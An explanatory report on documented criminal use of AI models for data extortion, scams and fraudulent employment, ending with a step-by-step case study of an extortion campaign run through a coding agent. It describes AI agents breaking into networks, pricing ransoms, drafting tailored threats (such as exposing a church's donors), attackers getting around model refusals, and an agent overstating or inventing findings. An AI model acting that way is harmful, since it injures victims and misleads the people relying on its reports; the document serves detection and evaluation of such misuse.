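# Documented use of AI models in extortion and fraud operations

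## The crimes, the reports and the steps from victim to money

AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can write text, translate, analyse documents and produce working software, which makes them useful to criminals for much the same reasons as to other users. Since February 2024, security firms and the companies that build the models have published accounts of criminals and government-linked groups using them. Many of these accounts describe crimes committed for money, such as stealing company records for ransom, running romance scams, setting up fake trading platforms and getting remote jobs under false names. All of these crimes existed before the models, so the useful question in each case is which part of the work the AI took over and how much that part mattered to getting the money.

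### The crimes

Data extortion means stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish or sell it. If the organisation doesn't pay, the criminal can still earn money by selling the data. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can charge for the key that unlocks them. Many intruders do both, copying the files before they encrypt them. Good backups let a company restore encrypted files without paying, but they don't stop the criminal from publishing or selling the stolen copies.

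In phishing, a criminal impersonates someone the victim trusts, through messages or websites, so that the victim gives up a password, a card number or a payment. The criminal makes money by draining the victim's accounts, selling the login details or keeping the payment.

In a conversational scam, the criminal exchanges messages with the victim, sometimes for weeks, and profits when the victim believes a false story and sends money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds by the story used. In a romance scam, the criminal poses as a potential partner and asks for more and more money. In an investment scam, the victim puts money into a company that does not exist. In a task scam, the victim does trivial online jobs for fictional earnings, then pays real money to try to withdraw them. In a recovery scam, criminals pose as lawyers or officials who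 can recover money lost to an earlier scam, and charge fees for the service.

Real operations mix these schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. Its staff used invented dating personas to win people's trust before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold. Some staff may have been victims themselves. Their conversations with ChatGPT touched on debts, fines, detention and escape attempts, which fits journalists' reports of forced labour in the region's scam compounds.

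Fraudulent employment means getting and keeping a job, nearly always a remote one, under a false or borrowed identity. The criminal collects the salary, and the employer often receives real work in return. The best-documented cases involve North Korean workers whose pay goes to their government. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) cites FBI assessments that put these proceeds at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

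### From victim to money

Different as they are, these crimes pass through the same five steps.

1. Find a victim.
2. Gain access to the victim's systems, or gain the victim's trust.
3. Take something of value, or make a demand.
4. Receive payment.
5. Launder it, which means moving the money through other accounts, currencies or people until its source is hard to trace and the criminal can spend it.

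A monetization step is any step that brings a crime closer to spendable money. In data extortion, the intruder gets in through a stolen password or a flaw in an exposed machine, copies the data and then makes the demand. What happens next depends on whether the victim gives in. In fraudulent employment, the fraudster finds an employer to target through a job advertisement, gains its trust in the interview and is then paid every month without having to threaten anyone.

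Most of the work in a scam goes into building trust. OpenAI's investigators call the stages of a scam the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up an emotion such as affection, greed or fear) and the sting (extracting the money). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a romance and investment scam that followed this pattern. The scammers commented on a target's public posts, moved to direct messages, and within days proposed switching to a more private app. There they sent affectionate messages, then boasted about investment profits, and finally pressured the victim to put money into a trading app. Each time the victim tried to withdraw money, they gave a new excuse. Some of the conversations included references to transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether the transfers took place. Developers' reports often contain less detail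 about this stage because payment and laundering happen mostly at banks and exchanges rather than in chats with a model.

The chain matters for judging claims about AI because a crime earns nothing if any step fails. A scammer who can write to ten times as many people does not earn ten times as much without enough staff to handle the replies and enough accounts to receive the payments.

### Adviser, tool builder, operator

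An AI can play three roles in any of these steps. One is as an adviser that answers questions. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that an investment scam group, very likely from Nigeria, asked ChatGPT how to use social media advertising to reach wealthy people in Latin America. A person still had to place the advertisements, whatever the model answered.

As a tool builder, the AI produces software or other tools that people then use. Anthropic found a person in Britain who had developed ransomware with Claude and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the encryption without Claude. Buyers can use the ransomware without AI, so banning the seller's account stops further development with Claude but does not affect copies already sold.

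As an operator, the AI carries out the step itself. In the scam OpenAI named "Date Bait", advertisements for a fake dating agency led young Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot handled the opening conversation without staff, offering a menu of women and relationships, and then directed the men to Telegram, where human staff joined in.

These labels fit individual steps better than whole operations. According to OpenAI, the "Date Bait" group also asked ChatGPT for technical advice on connecting its software to OpenAI's models, and had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Translation, one of the most common uses of AI in scams, is hard to label. When a scammer has a live chat translated, the victim reads words that the model wrote, but a person decides what to say, pastes the text in and sends the result.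 The AI therefore does rather more than an adviser but less than an operator.

The operator's part grew with the arrival of coding agents. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that writes and runs code and commands by itself to reach a goal the user describes in ordinary language. The agent issues a command, the computer runs it, and the model uses the output to produce the next command. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or needs the user. The user can also leave a file of standing instructions, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

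Programmers use this loop to build and repair software, but it works the same way on a network the user has no right to enter. An intruder using an ordinary chatbot has to copy each suggestion to the victim's system, try it, and copy the error message back. An agent does these steps itself, so one person can run several agents against several victims at once.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes widely varying levels of human supervision. At one end, people got conversational help with malware. In other cases, agents executed commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. At the other end, groups of agents worked on multiple victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money. Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm as separate,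 because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Uplift, which is a separate question, means how much more a criminal achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A chatbot acting as an operator may provide little uplift if it replaces a worker who is cheap and easy to find, while a few answers from an adviser may provide a lot if the person asking would otherwise have given up.

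### Who reports, and how an investigation runs

A threat-intelligence report is a published account, by an AI developer or a security firm, of misuse it has found and usually stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish them regularly. OpenAI's come from a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers, whose principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, previously worked on threat intelligence at Meta. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's own model, Gemini, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which victims call in after a break-in. Google can therefore sometimes see a crime from the victim's side, while a company that only makes models sees what the criminal typed.

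Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Much of the detection is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that monitor live traffic for a particular kind of violation. Because a single request can look harmless, another system summarizes individual exchanges and checks for signs of misuse across the whole account. Staff also compare an account's activity with normal patterns and monitor the forums where criminals advertise. Other cases start with a tip, such as the one from WhatsApp that led OpenAI to the Poipet network.

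Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The evidence can be indirect, such as the language of the prompts or the user's working hours, so investigators tend to qualify their attributions with words like "likely". Occasionally the evidence is more direct, as when one "Date Bait" user gave "scammer" as an occupation while asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

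Disruption mostly means banning the accounts. A ban cuts off access to only one company's models, and OpenAI notes that large scam centres often try to start again with altered habits. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Nimmo describes a political influence operation that tried to return after OpenAI banned it, fell silent for about ten weeks, and later appeared in a report from Anthropic, which had also caught and banned it. Nimmo could not say where it went next.

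The last two stages therefore matter as much as the ban. Developers use what they have learned to build new classifiers. They also share indicators, which are technical traces, such as web domains and network addresses, that other companies can use to recognise the same people in their own systems. While investigating accounts with possible North Korean links, OpenAI found web addresses hosting malicious programs that security vendors apparently did not yet know about. It submitted the addresses to a public scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the programs. Developers also benefit from what other companies find. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts using internet infrastructure that other firms had already exposed. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending any prompts.

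### The record since 2024

Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describe OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024), was published on 14 February 2024 and covered five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which OpenAI had found with Microsoft. The groups used OpenAI's models mainly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, added only limited capabilities beyond those of freely available tools. Its report on covert political influence, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), followed on 30 May.

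Crime for money became prominent in 2025. In February OpenAI published its first scam case, the Cambodian romance and investment scheme, and a deceptive employment scheme that resembled North Korea's. Anthropic issued a threat report in March. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included a task scam, probably Cambodian, and more employment schemes. In August Anthropic described its first case of a coding agent acting as operator in an extortion campaign, which targeted at least 17 organisations. By October OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since the series began. On 5 November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in active use that used AI to change its behaviour while running. That month Anthropic also documented largely autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group.

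The cases of 2026 are much larger. OpenAI published "Date Bait" in February and its report on the Poipet network on 31 July. Anthropic's report of 10 September covers thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them reached the data of roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier. The report also covers a set of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas conversed with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic selected these as its most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical misuse, so the growth from 17 organisations to 200 does not measure how fast AI-assisted crime as a whole has grown. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its most recent edition, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", on 16 November 2026.

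## How to judge a report of AI-assisted crime

Published reports of AI-assisted crime differ a lot in how much they establish. One may include a criminal's whole command history but nothing about whether anyone paid, while another may rest on a few chat messages and a guess at what the criminal did with the answers. Four questions help in judging any of these reports.

1. Did the step succeed, or did the criminal only attempt it?
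2. Did the AI carry it out, or did a person?
3. Did any money arrive?
4. Would it have happened without AI?

The answers can change from one step of a crime to the next, so it is worth asking about each step separately.

### Applying the questions

Attempts usually outnumber successes, so a headline that counts "targets" can be accurate even if few of them were breached. When a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage in September 2025, Anthropic counted roughly thirty targets and only a small number of successful break-ins. The gap can be much wider when criminals scan the internet for weak machines. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, recovered files from a criminal who used AI to build a tool for stealing passwords and keys from web servers. The tool's input list held 9,180 machines, but the stolen material came from 54.

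It is difficult to separate the AI's work from a person's, even with good records. Another operation in the Talos collection secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. At its peak it had 582 miners connected, and payment records confirm that money reached the criminal's wallet. The criminal also used AI widely on the servers involved. But in the recovered conversations the AI repairs login faults and schedules jobs, and nothing ties it to the mining software, so the payments are not evidence that the AI helped earn the money.

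A ransom demand or a model's estimate of what stolen data might sell for doesn't show that anyone paid. In the August 2025 extortion case, Anthropic describes demands of $75,000 to $500,000 but does not report any payment. Victims may still have paid, since those who do have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Talos describes an AI agent that copied a cryptocurrency app's database, including several hundred wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal, but does not report that the withdrawal went through.

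Nobody can rerun a crime without the AI, so any answer to the fourth question is an estimate. Some of the best evidence comes from what happened when the AI stopped helping. Talos found a person with little grasp of programming who had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic. Once the model began to object, the person had to argue with it over every repair, which suggests that they could not make the repairs alone. Another criminal switched to a model without safeguards after the first one refused to help, and continued with considerable success. In that case the first company's model mattered little, though AI as a whole may have mattered a great deal.

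### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer has the prompts, the files that users upload and the model's replies. It also has account data, such as the email address used to register, which can be strong evidence of who the user is. When OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts in 2025, it noted that the email address used to register at least one of them had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

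When someone uses a coding agent, the AI company also sees the agent's commands, known as tool calls, and their output, so it can often tell whether a password worked or a file copied successfully. In an ordinary chat, it sees only the user's requests and the model's replies. In one of OpenAI's October 2025 cases, a Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for pieces of code, many with legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models never ran the finished tools, and the company says it cannot verify what happened outside its platform.

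Account data can also point to a victim instead of the criminal if the criminal used a stolen API key, the secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic found that one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

A developer learns about payments and offline helpers only if the criminal mentions them to its model. It also can't see what the criminal does with rival models. A Chinese-language group that OpenAI reported on researched how to automate its phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead or which model it used. So a developer that sees someone drafting emails may be seeing a small part of an operation or most of it.

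Outside evidence sometimes helps show whether malware written with AI was used against victims. Anthropic followed a Russian-speaking malware developer whose programs appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that the malware may have been used against victims, but developers also upload their own malware to see whether security products detect it.

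### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show what is common. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail about what the user did.

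The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, groups these methods under 14 "tactics", such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

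Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user, including how clear their intent was, their technical skill and their efforts to avoid detection. Claude graded the skill from the user's prompts and tool use. Up to 35 more depended on how far the model could enable the harm and on the interface, with coding agents and direct programming access scoring highest. The last 30 depended on observed or possible consequences.

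Guru and colleagues add the three parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and they wanted such cases to stand out. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't be used to answer the questions about success or money.

Building tools was the most common use. Of the accounts in the sample, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, and 560 of those (67% of the sample) used it to develop malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. The catalogue's Impact tactic, which covers the final damage, made up 2.8% of observations, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because one account can produce many observations. Low figures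 for the late stages also don't prove that AI is of little use there, since attackers who never get into a network have no opportunity to use AI to move around in it.

The accounts that did use Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users as well. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. The Chinese espionage group mentioned above, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it catches misusing its models), used 30 and scored the maximum of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code to other tools so that the agent could move from one stage of an attack to the next, while people gave strategic direction and controlled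 the final download of data.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted attackers are becoming more dangerous, and they cite a matching change in technique. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated copying of data 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

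They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. In August 2025, close to the middle of the study period, Anthropic announced that it was developing a classifier for extortion carried out with coding agents. Such a classifier should pick out people working inside victims' networks, who have the highest scores, so the sample could become riskier even if criminals' behavior didn't change. However, Anthropic announced new methods for detecting malware at the same time, and the share of tool building still fell, so better detection doesn't easily explain the whole change. The points given for using a coding agent could also distort the trend, but probably not by much, because users who kept to one interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles whichever interface they used.

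The sample includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and who left enough material to analyse. The share of high-risk users among them therefore can't show how many criminals use AI or how much crime they commit with it.

For crimes committed for money, the catalogue itself is a bigger problem, because ATT&CK describes attacks on computer systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's summary describes the Impact tactic as mainly disrupting systems and destroying or tampering with data. Profit has a single entry, MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), which covers ransomware extortion, email fraud against businesses, "pig butchering" (investment scams built on a long false relationship), bank hacking and attacks on cryptocurrency networks. It has no subdivisions, and negotiating a ransom, collecting it and laundering it have no entries of their own. The 2.8% figure therefore combines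 wiping disks with demanding money, and can't be read as the share of AI use that went into getting paid.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Coding agents save records, often including every prompt, on the computers where they run. Criminals sometimes lose control of those records, and researchers can then study a crime without relying on the AI developer's account. Talos built its collection from such files. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

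Talos's main finding on uplift, published in August 2026, is that what AI can do for users depends largely on the skill they already have. The person with the flooding software got a basic working tool but could not improve it. The operator of a bulk-mail system knew email well but programming poorly, and the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. By contrast, a skilled group built more than a dozen specialised agents that carried out intrusions without human help, from the first search for weaknesses to lasting access. Talos found that this group had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

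This fits the cases well, but it is the analysts' judgement, not a measurement. Talos judged people's skill largely from the same files that showed their results, and a person whose project works tends to look skilled.

The finding also seems to contradict Guru and colleagues, who report that technical sophistication correlates only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. The Anthropic score reflects how concerning the use of AI was, while Talos assessed how well the results worked. A beginner who asks Claude for help inside a stolen network can get poor results and still receive a high risk score, because the request itself is very concerning.

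A second set of logs is harder to reconcile with Talos's view. The malware-analysis group OALABS, short for Open Analysis, described them in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. An attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and installed Claude Code and Codex there to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions. The copy of Claude was stolen from a software developer who used it to design websites, and the logs recorded both the developer's work and the attacker's.

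The sessions show break-ins at at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Refusals were rare. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker got around most of them.

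This case is strong on the first two of the four questions, because the break-ins succeeded and the agents did most of the technical work. It is also fairly strong on the fourth, because the attacker seems to have lacked the skill to do that work unaided. But nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made money, which is the third question. Claude produced a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the companies by projected dollar amounts, and the attacker obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling access. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a résumé with their full name on it, which showed their inexperience at hiding their identity, a task Claude wasn't handling.

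AI may make up for missing skill more fully in breaking into systems than in staying hidden or getting paid. But one attacker is weak evidence for this, and the logs may end before the attacker was paid.

Recovered logs come from people who left files where others could find them, so they probably under-represent careful criminals, who may also be better at getting paid. The files can also be incomplete. For the password-stealing tool, Talos had the criminal's standing instructions and the output but no conversation.

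Court records are among the best sources on payments and on the people an AI company never sees, because prosecutors can obtain bank records and testimony from accomplices. But these records appear late, and only for suspects the police have identified. Victims know whether they paid and what the attack cost them, but they usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands.

A report is easier to judge when outsiders can check its evidence. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 account of the Chinese espionage campaign because it included no technical indicators. A later breach of nine Mexican government agencies left forensic records that researchers could examine.

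### Old playbooks or a fundamental shift

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions about how much AI helps criminals. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that criminals and other hostile users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described the use of a coding agent for extortion as "a fundamental shift in how cybercriminals can scale their operations". Both companies sell the models they are assessing, so neither is neutral.

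OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had given the Russian-speaking malware developer anything unavailable from public sources. That only tests whether the information was new. Many people can find instructions but fail to follow them, and a model that does the work for them can help a lot without providing new information. This case was poorly suited to detecting that kind of help, since many of the developer's prompts already required deep knowledge of Windows. ChatGPT was also writing code for someone else to run, so the finding doesn't apply to agents that run the attack themselves.

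Anthropic's claim goes further than its evidence in the other direction. Anthropic states in its August 2025 report that one operator with AI can achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. To establish that, one would want to know how many organisations a comparable team breaks into in a month without AI and how many of them pay, but Anthropic gives neither figure. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic makes a similar claim, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and supports it with more and larger cases. But Anthropic also acknowledges there that criminals were searching the internet for weak systems and stealing data before AI, and that AI has increased the scale and severity of these crimes, which is close to OpenAI's position.

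The OALABS logs are a useful test because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic produced them. They support OpenAI's account of methods, since every method the attacker collected for making money, from extortion to email fraud, is older than the models. They also support Anthropic's account of labour, because a person who apparently could not have broken into 14 companies alone did so by giving the models vague instructions. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, were at least a generation old when OALABS published, so the logs may understate what newer models can do.

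The case that criminals are using AI to carry out old methods is stronger for scams. In a talk summarised in OpenAI's *AI Safety in the Real World*, the company's investigator Jack Stubbs said that most scammers are using AI to scale up old tricks, not to invent new ones. Doing an old trick at much greater scale can still help scammers a lot if the extra victims pay, but neither company had shown that they do.

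### Faults in published reports

Readers can spot some problems in a report itself. Anthropic's August 2025 report prints a ransom note, a "profit plan" and the extortionist's standing instructions to Claude Code, all labeled "simulated". Readers can't tell which words Claude or the criminal actually wrote, so quoting the note as the criminal's own text treats a reconstruction as evidence. The report's screenshots of forum advertisements for AI-built ransomware carry no such label and deserve more weight.

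The report also repeats text across two of its fraud cases, one about an online shop for stolen payment cards and the other about a service selling synthetic identities. The paragraphs on methods, impact and the person responsible are identical in both and describe the card shop. This is probably an editing mistake. Only one sentence is specific to the identity service, and it says that someone launched the service and used Claude for parts of the infrastructure. A table of AI-assisted crimes that lists the two cases as equally well documented would be wrong.

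A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management was a much more serious failure. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk products.

The number comes from the paper's own table of eight ransomware groups, led by LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548. The eight totals add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues labelled whole groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, without establishing that AI played a part in each one. The labels also look weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. Elsewhere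 the paper presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Security researchers attacked the paper later in 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the claim about their use of AI was unsupported and untrue. Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the method. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note saying an update was under way. Siegel replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now.

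By then the figure had spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) had told readers of a security trade site that AI had "powered" more than 80% of the attacks. That overstates the figure, which was a count of attacks by labelled groups. The executive summary of the paper that produced the figure had already exaggerated it, stating that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

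## An AI-run extortion campaign, step by step: the August 2025 case

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which one person, whom it calls GTG-2002, used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data, work out what each might pay and write the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and did not encrypt the victims' files. Anthropic and others call the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which someone describes the software they want and has an AI write it. Anthropic gives unusual detail about the steps between the theft and the demand.

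The campaign targeted at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic named none of them. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. In one place Anthropic writes that the campaign was "potentially affecting" the 17. It describes data stolen from several of them, including a defence contractor and a financial institution, but does not show that the criminal stole data from all of them.

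Accounts of the timing also differ. Anthropic's August report puts the 17 organisations within "just the last month", while Gizmodo reports that the operation lasted more than three months. Both could be right if the criminal spent the earlier months preparing or attacking others. The difference matters for claims about speed, since 17 organisations in one month is about one every two days, while over three months it is about one every five. The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates its discovery to June. Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it found the operation, so one of those dates is probably wrong.

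### Getting in

Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to log in remotely and picked out those that looked vulnerable. Inside a network, it searched for important machines, collected more passwords and copied data. Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*, transcribed on Hugging Face, explains that the targets shared a type of remote-access system for which the criminal had passwords or hoped to get them. The criminal was not after any particular industry.

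Because GTG-2002 broke into whatever systems were weak, it then had to find out who each victim was, what the files contained and how much the victim could afford to pay. An extortionist who picks a company for its wealth already has a rough idea of what to demand. A church and a defence contractor keep different kinds of records and fear different kinds of exposure. One person would need a long time to read all these files, but a language model can do it quickly.

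Anthropic's report includes a sample session summary, which Anthropic labels a simulation. In it, the criminal asks Claude to connect to several access points and identify the organisations behind them, then drops several companies to focus on a government financial institution.

### Sorting the data and setting the price

Claude first sorted the stolen material by how the attacker could make money from it. It extracted thousands of individual records from several organisations, containing identity numbers, addresses, bank details and medical information. The material from the defence contractor included documents that fall under American arms-export controls.

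Criminals can sell stolen bank details to other criminals, who can use them. A list of church donors is probably worth more to the church, which may pay to keep it private. Alex Moix, one of Anthropic's investigators, describes such a case in the video on Hugging Face. Claude had collected information about a church's members and donors, and the criminal asked it to analyse the data and develop an extortion scheme. Claude proposed threatening to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave, which might harm parishioners enough that the church would pay.

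To set the demand, Claude read the victim's own financial records. It also estimated what the data would fetch on criminal markets. The two figures do different jobs. The resale estimate suggests the least an extortionist should accept for keeping the data off the market, and the victim's accounts suggest the most it could pay. (Nothing stops a criminal from taking the ransom and selling the data anyway.)

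Anthropic writes that Claude calculated "optimal" ransom amounts, but it has published no evidence that they were optimal. Showing that would require data on how victims responded to higher and lower demands. Some of Claude's inputs were also much more reliable than others. It could take a cash balance straight from a stolen document, where the criminal could check it, but the resale value of a database and the chance that a victim would pay were guesses.

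There is good reason to distrust such guesses. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, so the people running the campaign had to check its results. They could check a password by trying it, but a bad ransom estimate is much harder to catch because a victim who ignores a demand doesn't usually explain whether the amount was the problem.

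In the extortion section of its report, Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 for the ransom demands, payable in Bitcoin. Elsewhere in the report, and in its shorter announcement, it writes that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but it may have rounded the top of the range or left out a few unusually large demands. If all 17 organisations had received a demand within the range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but Anthropic doesn't state how many received one.

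### Profit plans and ransom notes

Claude also wrote "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from one victim's data. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort the individuals whose details were in it.

The sample plan that Anthropic published, also a simulation, targets an organisation that depends on donations. Its first three options are to blackmail the organisation, sell parts of its data, and demand money from major donors, with placeholders for the blackmail's estimated chance of success, the data prices and the sums to demand from donors. A fourth option combines all three. The plan recommends approaching the organisation first and trying the other options later, so a refusal to pay would not have ended the crime.

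An experienced extortionist would already know these options, but Claude worked them out for each victim using that victim's own records. How much this helped depends on whether the criminal acted on the plans. Anthropic describes no completed sale of data and no approach to an individual donor or patient.

Claude also tailored the ransom notes to each victim. It included exact financial figures and the number of employees, which helped to show that the theft was real, and based its threats on the regulations of the victim's industry. Each note gave the victim 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that increased if they delayed, and listed a contact email address unique to that victim. Claude designed the notes to look alarming, and they appeared on victims' machines at start-up.

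Anthropic's simulated note shows how such tailoring might work for a defence manufacturer. It threatens to inform export regulators, tax authorities, customers, competitors and the press, and presents the ransom as a fraction of what exposure would cost. Much of this pressure depends on knowing who the company would least want to find out about the theft. A generic note could threaten publication but could not identify the contracts at risk.

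### What the criminal supplied

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with preferred attack methods and a way to prioritize targets. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" because Claude still decided how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Moix says in the video that the criminal also told Claude to use whatever other knowledge it had and keep trying until it succeeded. After that, the criminal nudged it occasionally as Claude moved from one victim to the next.

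The criminal also supplied some of the access. Anthropic's simulated summary mentions "supplied access details", and in November Anthropic wrote that the intrusions had begun with remote-access systems that were already compromised. Claude probably started with a way into some victims' systems. Neither account shows how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the breaking in Claude did.

The criminal also needed somewhere to receive the money. The simulated plan refers to a cryptocurrency wallet that was ready for use and lists anonymous email services. Anthropic does not say who set up the wallet or the email accounts. The criminal must have controlled the wallet to spend any ransom, and probably controlled the email accounts too.

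Anthropic has described the roles of the criminal and Claude in rather different ways. In August, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". The two statements are compatible if Klein meant that Claude worked on every stage, not that it worked alone. But Anthropic's emphasis changed along with its use of the case, which it presented in August as a new level of AI involvement and in November as less autonomous than the Chinese espionage campaign. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, but has given no such estimate for GTG-2002.

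The table applies the four questions about success, the AI's part, money and uplift to each step. "Presumably" marks an inference from how the crime works.

| Step | AI's part | Person's part | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and getting in | Scanned for weak systems, entered networks, collected passwords | Wrote the standing instructions, supplied some access details, steered | How many break-ins succeeded, and how many the criminal could have managed alone |
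| Taking data | Chose and copied files | Set the goal | How much data each victim lost |
| Sorting data | Extracted and organised thousands of records | Asked for the analysis | How accurate the sorting was, and how much time it saved |
| Setting the demand | Read the victim's finances, estimated resale value, proposed a sum | Presumably approved or changed the sum | Whether the sums were realistic |
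| Comparing ways to profit | Wrote plans for blackmail, data sales and pressure on individuals | Asked for a scheme and presumably chose from it | Whether the criminal tried anything except blackmail |
| Making the demand | Wrote and designed the notes | Presumably provided the wallet and controlled the email accounts | How many victims received a note, and whether a plainer note would have worked as well |
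| Negotiating and collecting | None described | Presumably all of it | Whether any victim replied or paid |
| Laundering | None described | Presumably all of it | Whether there was any money to launder |

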